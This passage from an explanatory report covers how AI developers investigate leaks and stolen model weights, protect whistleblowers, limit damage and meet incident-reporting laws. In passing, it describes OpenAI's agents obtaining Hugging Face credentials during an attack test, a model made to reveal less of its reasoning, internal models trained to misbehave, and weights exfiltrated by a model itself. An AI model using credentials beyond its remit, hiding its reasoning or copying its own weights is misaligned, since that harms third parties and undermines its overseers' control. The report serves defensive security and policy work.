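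That would save investigators a lot of reading, but the result is mainly a list of people who had access. If a board member described a plan to a reporter over the phone, the tool could still return the names of every engineer who had opened the relevant file. Staff messages may also include confidential reports to lawyers or regulators, so a company should restrict what the tool can read.

### The Supreme Court's search for a leaker

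The US Supreme Court did not find the person who leaked a draft opinion in 2022, although its list was much shorter than 400 people and every employee on it cooperated. On 2 May, Politico published the draft majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case in which the Court later ended the constitutional right to abortion. The next day the Chief Justice announced that he had told the Marshal, the official in charge of the Court's security, to investigate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023) presented her findings on 19 January 2023.

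The Marshal's team counted 82 employees, besides the Justices, who had access to the draft. Seventy were on the email list that received it on 10 February, eight more received it on 22 March, two opened it by other means, and two could have seen paper copies. Thirty-four people confirmed printing it, many of them more than once, and another four were not sure whether they had.

Investigators then held 126 interviews with 97 employees, including at least 15 who were not among the 82. They warned each person that refusing to answer could lead to dismissal, but promised that prosecutors could not use the answers in a criminal case unless the answers were knowingly false. A private company can also threaten dismissal, but it cannot promise that prosecutors won't use the answers. Everyone denied leaking the draft and swore to it in an affidavit, at the risk of prosecution for lying. A few admitted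 in their affidavits that they had told their spouses about the draft or the vote.

The technical work was equally thorough and also failed to identify the leaker. Investigators collected Court laptops and phones, and employees voluntarily handed over call and text records for their personal phones. The team checked whether anyone had researched the law on leaking. Outside specialists compared the image that Politico had published with pages from the Court's printers and copiers. They also found usable fingerprints on one item, but no match of interest. The investigators looked closely at anyone with links to reporters and at people who seemed disgruntled, stressed or angry about the decision, although anger about an abortion case must have been common among people who leaked nothing.

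Poor records made many of these searches almost worthless as evidence. Some networked printers had logged very little. Many others were desk printers that typically stored records of only their last 60 documents. The draft circulated 12 weeks before the investigation began, so a desk printer that handled more than one document per working day would have lost any trace of a copy made on the first day. The team had little chance of finding anything relevant in the logs of the 46 desk printers it examined, and it found nothing.

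The Marshal concluded that she could not identify anyone by a preponderance of the evidence, the more-likely-than-not standard. She thought an outside hack was unlikely but could not rule it out entirely. She also could not rule out that somebody had simply left a copy in a public place.

Critics soon pointed out that the published report covered only employees. The Marshal then said in a separate statement that she had spoken to all the Justices but had not thought she needed to ask them for affidavits. She works for the Justices, so it would have been hard for her to insist. The Court asked Michael Chertoff, a former judge and Secretary of Homeland Security, to review her work, and he called it thorough "within their legal authorities". Above the Law's *Everything You Need To Know About The Supreme Court Leak Report* noted that this might mean no more than that the team had done what the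 Chief Justice authorised. CNN later reported that the Court had already been paying Chertoff's security firm for other work, which made him a less independent reviewer than he had appeared.

### Reporting that the leaker was not found

The Marshal's report is still a good model for a company that has to announce that it could not identify a leaker. She stated the standard of proof, said how many people she had questioned, described the gaps in the records and set out the explanations she could not rule out. She also withheld the names of employees who had received extra scrutiny, because the evidence did not show that any of them was responsible. The Justices were less careful in their own statement, which called the leak an "extraordinary betrayal of trust" although the Marshal had not ruled out an accident.

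A developer could write, for example: "We have not identified the source. We checked the records of 400 employees but not those of our two suppliers, and the server kept no download logs before 3 March. We cannot exclude an intruder or an accident." It should not claim that no employee was responsible, because the evidence would not show that. It should also not announce that it has narrowed the search to five people, since at least four would be innocent and their colleagues would probably guess who they were.

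The company should tell the people it searched when it has finished investigating them, and delete their private material unless the law requires the company to keep it. It should also decide what new evidence would reopen the inquiry. Otherwise, a manager may keep treating someone as a suspect for years because of one unexplained match.

### Leakers whom the law protects

An anonymous leaker may be selling secrets to a competitor or exercising a legal right, and a company often can't tell which from the leak alone. If a newspaper publishes the results of a failed safety test, for example, the employee who supplied them might also have sent them to the state attorney general or complained to a manager months earlier. If the company identifies and dismisses her, a court may find that it punished her for a protected report.

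California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which are serious events that developers must report. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists or outside safety organisations as recipients. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

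Under SB 53, if the employee shows that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. A leak inquiry that tried to identify who made such a report would defeat the channel's purpose.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. The EU AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that Act. The Directive can also protect people who go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time, generally within three months, or if there was an imminent danger to the public. A person who leaked anonymously keeps this protection if the employer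 later identifies them. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another justification. The Directive would not cover an employee who leaked a product's launch date, because that does not report a breach.

US federal law has more gaps. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. They recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. They also describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male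 employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, so the burden of proof in these laws matters a great deal.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of these gaps. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report dangers to the public or security weaknesses that could let somebody steal AI technology. A developer investigating a leaked memo about its poor security could therefore find that the bill protected the memo's author for disclosing it, at least to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

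Regulators can also punish an executive for trying to identify an anonymous source. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior employee recruited by its chief executive, Jes Staley, and Staley's own role in dealing with that person's past conduct. Staley asked the bank's security team to find the author of one of the letters. The team sought help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author. In 2018 two British regulators fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They found that he should have recognised his conflict of interest and kept his distance from the search, but did not find that he had acted dishonestly.

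Before a company tries to identify a leaker, someone independent should check whether the leaked material describes danger or wrongdoing. If it does, the company can investigate the allegation without knowing who made it. The company can still look for the leaker if, for example, that person also published the model's source code, but it should get legal advice first and limit who learns the name.

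### Unmasking posters and journalists' sources

A company that cannot identify a leaker from its own records may ask a court to order someone else to reveal the source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had told two websites about an unreleased audio device. It sued unnamed defendants and obtained permission to demand information from the email provider of Jason O'Grady, who ran one of the sites. A California appeals court blocked the demand because a federal privacy law did not allow Apple to get the contents of emails from the provider in a civil lawsuit. The court also held that the people running the sites were entitled to the same protection for their sources as other journalists, and that Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means.

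A weak internal inquiry can therefore undermine an AI developer's later request to a court, because judges are reluctant to make a journalist name a source if the company could have identified the leaker by questioning its own employees properly. The court did not rule that leaking trade secrets was lawful, and Apple could still pursue the leaker if it found that person another way.

Anonymous people who post material themselves have a different protection. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, a 2001 New Jersey case, the judges required a company to try to notify the poster, identify the exact statements it objected to, and present enough evidence to support each part of its claim. A judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Courts in other states have adopted similar tests.

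Copyright law offers a faster route. Without first suing anybody, a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires a website to identify a user who posted a copy of the owner's work. Twitter used this procedure against the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2023 after a user posted parts of Twitter's source code. The procedure suits code and documents better than model weights, because it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights. If the poster used a false name and a throwaway email address, the website may have little information that identifies them.

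### Dismissals for leaking at Meta and OpenAI

Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence against them was.

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document of safety ideas with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He believes OpenAI used this as a pretext to dismiss him for taking concerns about its security to the board. The blogger thezvi finds his claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI denied that those concerns had led to his dismissal.

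OpenAI's best-documented leak inquiry began after The Information published an article on 1 September 2026 about Astra, the company's newest model. The article claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to a Wall Street Journal account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI opened an investigation within weeks. Its security team called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones.

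Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped review the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in meetings held at the same hour. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

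Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak said that using them was basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an employee is the leaker, and that 90% of leakers and half of innocent employees use disappearing messages. Learning that the employee uses them would raise the probability only to about 31%. The percentages are invented, but the increase stays small as long as many innocent employees use them too. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

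### OpenAI's case and the researchers' replies

OpenAI gave its reasons in general terms. It told AFP on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. In a longer statement on 9 October, it wrote that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduced that statement. OpenAI also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

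There is a reasonable case for strict rules about this kind of information, because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secret.

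CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust* reported that OpenAI insisted it tolerates good-faith mistakes and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three researchers disagree, and their accounts differ from one another in ways that matter:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when.
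- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, but said he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, she said, and had reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

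In an open letter, the three also denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. It should be possible to check this claim against emails and calendars, though only OpenAI can readily do so.

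The inquiry began as a search for whoever had leaked to The Information, but OpenAI's statement of 9 October accused the three of breaking rules on handling information, not of that leak. Breaking such rules takes less evidence to show, because a company can prove that an employee used an unapproved app without knowing what the messages said. The statement left open who the leaker was, but readers who saw the words "leak" and "fired" in the same story could easily have concluded that OpenAI had found its leaker.

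SB 53 would probably not protect what the researchers told Greenblatt or METR, since neither is among the recipients it lists for protected disclosures. It might protect concerns they raised with executives, if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger the law covers. OpenAI might then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The outcome would depend on what they reported and why OpenAI acted, and the public accounts are too vague to establish either.

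Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such organisations, and thezvi called the quality of those rules a key early test of the company's promises. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October and asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them.

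## Limiting the damage before the source is known

An investigation can take months and still fail, but a developer can start limiting the damage on the first day. Most of the useful steps act on a password, a server or a file, so they work the same way no matter who misused it. Cancelling an engineer's credentials, for example, shuts out whoever was using her account, even if it was the engineer herself. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials taken in July before it learned that OpenAI's agents had them.

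### Steps that suit every candidate source

The developer needs to address every possible source, because cancelling one account does nothing about a supplier's copy or a public folder. It can begin by replacing every credential that could open the leaked material, including those of suppliers and agents. A new password may not end sessions already logged in, so the developer has to close those too. It should make these changes at the same time, because an intruder who notices that one account has stopped working may hurry to use another.

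Once investigators have copied the evidence they need, staff can disconnect the affected servers and close any public links. *AI Security Priorities* suggests other measures for companies that provide models, such as isolating the servers that answer requests, revoking API access, halting fine-tuning, restricting what agents can do, and returning to an earlier version of a model. Returning to an earlier version makes sense if somebody may have tampered with the model, but it doesn't affect copies already outside the company.

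Few people need to open the weights in any given week, so the developer can suspend everyone else's access without stopping much work. Suspending the whole group also avoids marking one engineer as a suspect. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the network. At 100 megabits per second, four terabytes of weights would take nearly four days to leave, which gives staff time to notice. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the defences of AI companies, notes that Anthropic already has controls of this kind. They do little to protect source code, because a 60-megabyte file could leave in about five seconds at that speed.

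Every supplier that held a copy should check its own logs and replace its own keys. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Changing Anthropic employees' passwords would not have kept the group out.

The developer can also watch for signs that someone is using the material. Staff can search forums and code-hosting sites, and send secret test prompts to any suspicious model. They can leave a decoy password where the intruder found the real one, with an alarm that goes off if anyone tries it. Attempts to log in with a cancelled password are also worth recording because they show that somebody still has it.

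Someone must have the authority to order these measures at short notice. *AI Security Priorities* argues that companies should decide in advance who can take disruptive action. In June, OpenAI's on-call responders let the agents' test continue despite the warning signs. An engineer on a night shift will be reluctant to halt expensive work unless the rules clearly allow it.

### How likely a threat must be before acting

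A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. If a precaution costs 5, in any unit of money, and would prevent a loss of 200, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 5/200, or 2.5%. At exactly 2.5%, a developer that took the precaution 40 times would spend 200 and, on average, prevent one loss of 200.

An accusation has a much higher threshold. Suppose accusing the right person does 1 unit of good and accusing the wrong person does 9 units of harm. If p is now the probability that the accused person did it, the average result is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9, or 10p − 9, which is positive only when p is above 90%. More generally, if a wrong accusation does K units of harm and a right one does G units of good, the threshold is K/(K + G).

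In the earlier example of the lost file, each of twelve engineers had a probability of just under 6% of being the culprit. That justifies suspending access for all twelve if each suspension does 5 units of harm and the culprit would otherwise take something else, doing 200 units of harm. The probability is still far too low to justify accusing any of them.

These thresholds depend on several assumptions:

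- The precaution always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 5%.
- The loss is still preventable. After a thief has copied the weights, the developer may be certain of the theft, but a new password cannot undo it. The relevant chance is that of a further loss.
- Nothing else would have prevented the loss. If staff have already disconnected a server, replacing its passwords adds little protection, so the developer cannot credit both steps with the full 200.
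- The estimate of the loss is reasonable. Someone who puts it at 20,000 instead of 200 lowers the threshold to 0.025%, and can then justify almost any precaution, including a long shutdown. But averages also understate the importance of a loss that would ruin the company or endanger the public.

The accusation threshold also depends on the assumption that saying nothing does no harm. If leaving the culprit in place would do another 2 units of harm, a correct accusation gains 3 units and the threshold falls to 9/12, or 75%. Suspending everyone's access prevents much of that extra harm, which gives the developer a strong practical reason to do this first and wait for better evidence before accusing anyone.

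A company may also count only the harm to itself. A wrongful accusation could end an engineer's career but do her employer very little harm. If the employer rates the harm to itself at 1 instead of 9, it will accuse her if it thinks she is more than 50% likely to be the source. A fair calculation includes the harm to her, but it still does not replace the legal standards of proof.

### What the thief's identity changes

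After someone steals a model's weights, the developer can still close the route the thief used, but its options for dealing with the stolen copy depend on who has it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources: amateurs (OC1), lone professionals (OC2), crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and leading institutions, mainly state agencies, carrying out routine operations (OC4) or their highest-priority ones (OC5). Because the classes don't cover attackers' motives, the likely uses below are informed guesses.

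| Thief | Ability to run a large model | Likely use | Prospects of recovery | Government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or lone professional (OC1–OC2) | Would probably rent servers | Publication, sale or extortion | Fair before publication, almost none afterwards | Police, to find the thief |
| Insider (OC3) | Depends on a new employer or buyer | A new job, sale or publication | Best if investigators identify the person quickly | Police and courts |
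| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Can rent servers or use hacked ones | Extortion, sale, fraud or hacking | Poor, because it can hide copies | Police in several countries |
| State agency (OC4–OC5) | Has or can obtain data centres | Espionage, weapons work or AI research | Almost none | Intelligence agencies and diplomats |

RAND puts insiders and syndicates in one class because their capabilities are comparable, but a developer would respond to them very differently. A court can order an engineer to hand over a laptop, while a syndicate may promise to delete its copy in return for a ransom. The developer would have no way to check that the syndicate had deleted it.

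A model that takes up terabytes needs far more memory than a home computer has, so anyone running a copy would need servers. Someone who rents them is easier to stop than someone who owns them, because the cloud company can close the account. The developer can ask cloud companies to look out for the model even if it doesn't know who might be running it, though these companies may be unable or unwilling to inspect customers' files.

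In an informal forum post, Banerjee doubted that thieves would make much money by selling public access to a stolen model, since they could not match the original developer's prices. He thought a state might sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, but the weights would be worth little if freely available models were only a few months behind. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research could be much more valuable. Banerjee expected a state to avoid publishing weights because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations, whereas an activist might publish them on principle. If he is right, silence after a theft is not reassuring, because the most capable thieves have the strongest reasons to keep the theft secret.

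The possible damage also depends on which model was stolen. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, developers keep internal versions that will answer any request, for use in safety tests, and others deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief who takes either kind has no safeguards to remove, so even an amateur could do harm that would otherwise require some skill.

The same essay puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly RAND's third level, which should stop most criminal syndicates and insiders but not a state with greater resources. Even so, a successful theft doesn't show that the thief was probably a state, because insiders and criminals may make many more attempts, and a defence that stops most of them will still miss some. The contractor case also shows that a group can sometimes get in without defeating the main defences.

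While the thief is unknown, the developer should assume that somebody can run the model. A thief can spend weeks looking for ways around the safeguards on a private copy, then use them against the version that the developer still offers to customers, so the developer should test and strengthen that version too. It also makes sense to contact the government early. A call takes little effort compared with the potential loss, so even weak evidence is enough to justify one, and the developer can do least alone if a state is behind the theft.

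### Plans for the period after a theft

Detailed public plans for limiting the damage before the source is known are hard to find. RAND's study left the question out of its scope. *AI Security Priorities*, which RAND researchers helped to write two years later, found that existing response plans largely did not cover model theft, and that there were no clear ways to detect it, attribute it or repair the damage. The paper recommends written playbooks for each kind of organisation involved, and exercises in which staff practise responding to a theft.

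It also found no clear US government commitments to protect privately owned models or to punish attacks on them. It proposes a deterrence strategy that could include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for stealing weights, but notes that no government office is responsible for developing one. These responses would depend on identifying the thief. The paper says the government usually succeeds in attributing major cyber operations, but finds it harder to produce proof that convinces the public.

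*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that before releasing an advanced model, a developer write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment. If the case claimed that outsiders could not obtain the weights, a leak or theft would weaken that claim no matter who was responsible, so the response could begin before the source was known. The proposal leaves open how much an agency could do about a copy it cannot locate.

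### What takedowns achieved for Claude Code

Developers have better-established tools for leaked documents and code. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can ask a website to remove a copy of its work even if the owner doesn't know who posted it. The website avoids liability if it acts promptly. The person who posted the copy can object, and the website can restore it after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues.

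Anthropic tried to limit the damage after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a public software package contained a file that pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage. The archive held about 1,900 files. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, the tool's creator, said that staff had got one manual step wrong and that nobody lost their job. The company knew the source of the leak almost immediately, but it had no list of who had downloaded the code. According to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a post on X with a purported link to the code received more than 30 million views.

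Anthropic's takedown request to GitHub named one repository and nearly 100 forks, which are users' linked copies. GitHub had promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) not to disable forks automatically unless a request explicitly included them. But Anthropic also alleged in its request that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent, Ars Technica reported. GitHub therefore disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, including many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic then reduced the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That was about 1% of what GitHub had disabled, although some of the restored repositories may have contained leaked code that Anthropic had not identified.

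The takedowns removed easily found copies from a very popular site and may have slowed the spread, but they did not make the code secret again. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reported that a student, Sigrid Jin, published a recreated version called Claw Code, which users forked almost 100,000 times. International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) quoted the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who argued that a "clean-room" rewrite in another programming language broke no copyright and that nobody could remove it. He may be too confident, because programmers doing a clean-room rewrite normally don't see the original code, and a translation made directly from leaked files could still infringe.

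Criminals took advantage of the demand for the leaked code. SoylentNews' *Claude source code leaked?* relayed a report that a repository posing as the leak contained programs that stole passwords and credit card details. Its link had appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. Takedowns are more clearly useful against fakes like this, because they protect people who would otherwise download them.

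Anthropic also had to assume that attackers would read the real code. The security company Tanium warned that they could study how the tool handled local files and applied its safeguards. A takedown cannot fix a weakness that an attacker has already found, so engineers need to look for weaknesses and fix them while lawyers try to get the copies removed.

### Notices to recipients and offers to rivals

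Copyright protects the text of a program even after millions of people have read it, but not the ideas in it. Trade secret law can protect ideas, but only while they are not generally known and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer still has a secret to protect if it has reached only three companies, but would struggle to show that much of it remained secret after 30 million views.

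Under US law, a person can be liable for using a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly. Similar rules cover secrets disclosed by accident, if the recipient learns of the mistake before relying significantly on the information. A written notice makes it hard for a recipient to claim ignorance afterwards, so the developer should send one quickly. The notice doesn't have to say who leaked the material.

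A notice to someone who has received the material should describe it well enough for them to find it, without revealing more of it. The notice should ask the recipient to stop using and sharing the material, to keep it sealed until both sides agree how to return or delete it, and to say where it came from, which may identify the source. The developer should not use such notices to scare people out of going to regulators, because US federal law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

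A rival company that receives an offer of stolen weights or code should not open the files, bargain with the seller or ask for a sample. In the US, knowingly buying stolen trade secrets is a crime. The employee who received the offer should pass it to the company's lawyers, who can preserve the message and alert the owner or the police. The law does not generally require a company to report such an offer, but a company that stayed silent would look bad if the material were later found on its servers.

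Reporting an offer of stolen material can also help identify the source. In 2006 PepsiCo received a letter offering confidential Coca-Cola documents and told Coca-Cola, which went to the FBI. An undercover agent posed as a buyer, and the investigation led to an executive assistant at Coca-Cola. A thief who wants to be paid has to contact somebody, and that may give investigators more evidence than the theft itself did.

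If the leaked material is already public, a rival should tell its engineers not to read it. Engineers who have already read it should report it and stay off competing work while lawyers assess the risk. The rival should also keep dated records of its own research, because it may later have to prove that it reached a similar design independently.

### Closing an unsolved case

A developer can keep its precautions in place after it stops looking for the culprit. Before it ends the search, it should block or start monitoring every route that investigators haven't ruled out. If they can't tell whether the file left through a staff laptop or a supplier's server, for example, the developer has to secure both.

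The same threshold calculation can help the developer decide when to stop searching. Suppose the next search would cost 5 and has a 2% chance of identifying the culprit, which would be worth 100. On average the search gains only 2, so it is not worth doing. If it might also reveal a route that a thief could use again, the developer should add the value of preventing that theft, which may make the search worth doing.

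The closing record should list the open explanations, how probable investigators consider each one, the gaps in the records, and who will receive new evidence. Otherwise a useful tip may arrive after the original team has left, and nobody will recognise it.

Investigators should reopen the case if the stolen material appears with a mark identifying its recipient, somebody tries a cancelled password, police find the files on a seized computer, or another company describes an intruder who used the same methods. They should also reopen it if they discover that a log they trusted was incomplete, because that would weaken every conclusion they drew from it.

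A second leak is a reason to re-examine the first, even if the developer thinks it has explained both. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, noted that the Claude Code exposure came days after Anthropic accidentally revealed Mythos. A faulty software release exposed the code, while a badly configured publishing system exposed the plans for Mythos. The two mistakes could be bad luck, but they could also point to a common weakness in how the company checked what it made public.

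The developer also needs to keep the evidence long enough to use it. Under US federal trade secret law, the developer generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have done so. That period may begin before it knows whom to sue, so it should ask its lawyers about suing an unnamed defendant well before the deadline.

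## Reporting duties under AI laws

The European Union and three US states require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the authorities. None of them requires a developer to name whoever was responsible. To work out whether it must report, a developer that suspects someone has copied its weights needs evidence of what happened to the weights and, in the three states, of whether anyone has died or been injured as a result.

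### The four regimes

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the European market, must report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, sets deadlines in days, which the Act does not. Companies can follow the chapter voluntarily as a way of complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta declined, but it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations.

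California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) has the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. National Law Review notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028, but gives no separate start date for incident reports. So in December 2026, only the European and Californian duties apply.

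All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The table compares how the rules would apply to a developer whose weights somebody has taken.

| | EU Code of Practice (Measures 9.1–9.4) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
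|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act's duty in force since August 2025; Code voluntary | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Trigger for missing weights | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California |
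| Knowledge required | Knowledge, or suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", of the model's involvement | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 5 days for a breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk |
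| Contents | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence of its involvement, response, advice to authorities; later, root causes and related patterns | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena | Same as New York |
| Updates | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | None mentioned by National Law Review |
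| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Must the report name the source? | No | No | No | No |

The states' maximum fines are small compared with the value of a leading model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones. The EU's limit is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

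### How the Code treats suspicion

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly, or if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The initial report is due within five days after they become aware of the model's involvement, barring exceptional circumstances.

The Code's glossary defines the exfiltration of weights as access to them, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This makes it fairly clear that a model can be "involved" in the theft of its weights even if a person steals them and the model does nothing. Access by an intruder who doesn't copy the weights may also count. Whether accidents count is less clear. The Code lists accidental leakage among insider threats, but an employee who publishes the weights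 by mistake may have been authorised to open them.

The Code does not set a percentage for "reasonable likelihood". A developer would have good grounds to suspect theft in the earlier example, in which an engineer's account opened the weights at 2 a.m. shortly before a four-terabyte transfer. An anonymous forum post claiming a theft, with no sample of the weights, would probably not be enough on its own. Signatories still cannot ignore such a post, because Measure 9.1 requires them to look for signs of incidents in social media posts, press and police reports, research papers and incident databases.

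The wording leaves some doubt about when the five days begin. Suspicion is enough to require a report, but the deadline runs from the day a signatory becomes "aware" of the model's involvement. The safer course is to count from the day the suspicion became reasonable. A developer could claim that it was only suspicious, not aware, until its investigators finished, but that reading would make the words about suspicion almost pointless. The developer also needs a dated record of what its investigators knew, in case the AI Office later disagrees about when the suspicion became reasonable.

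Signatories provide the information "to the best of their knowledge". They can approximate dates, and must state in the report if they lack any of the required information. The culprit's name is not a separate required item. It might form part of the chain of events if the developer knew it, but a developer that doesn't know can write that it has not established who was responsible. This is much better than leaving the subject out, because it shows the AI Office that the developer considered the question.

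Investigators may not know enough to complete the root cause analysis in the first week, so the initial report can leave it out. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years. One of the recitals explaining the purpose of the European Commission chapter recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company that fears explaining a theft it does not yet understand. The recital adds that relevant information may already be lost or overwritten when a company learns of an incident, so companies need to start keeping records beforehand.

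### Whether a quiet theft is a serious incident

The Code lists the exfiltration of weights, but it is uncertain whether the Act requires anyone to report a theft that has caused no further harm. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not include theft of weights. An explanatory recital in the Act mentions model theft, but as a danger that developers must guard against.

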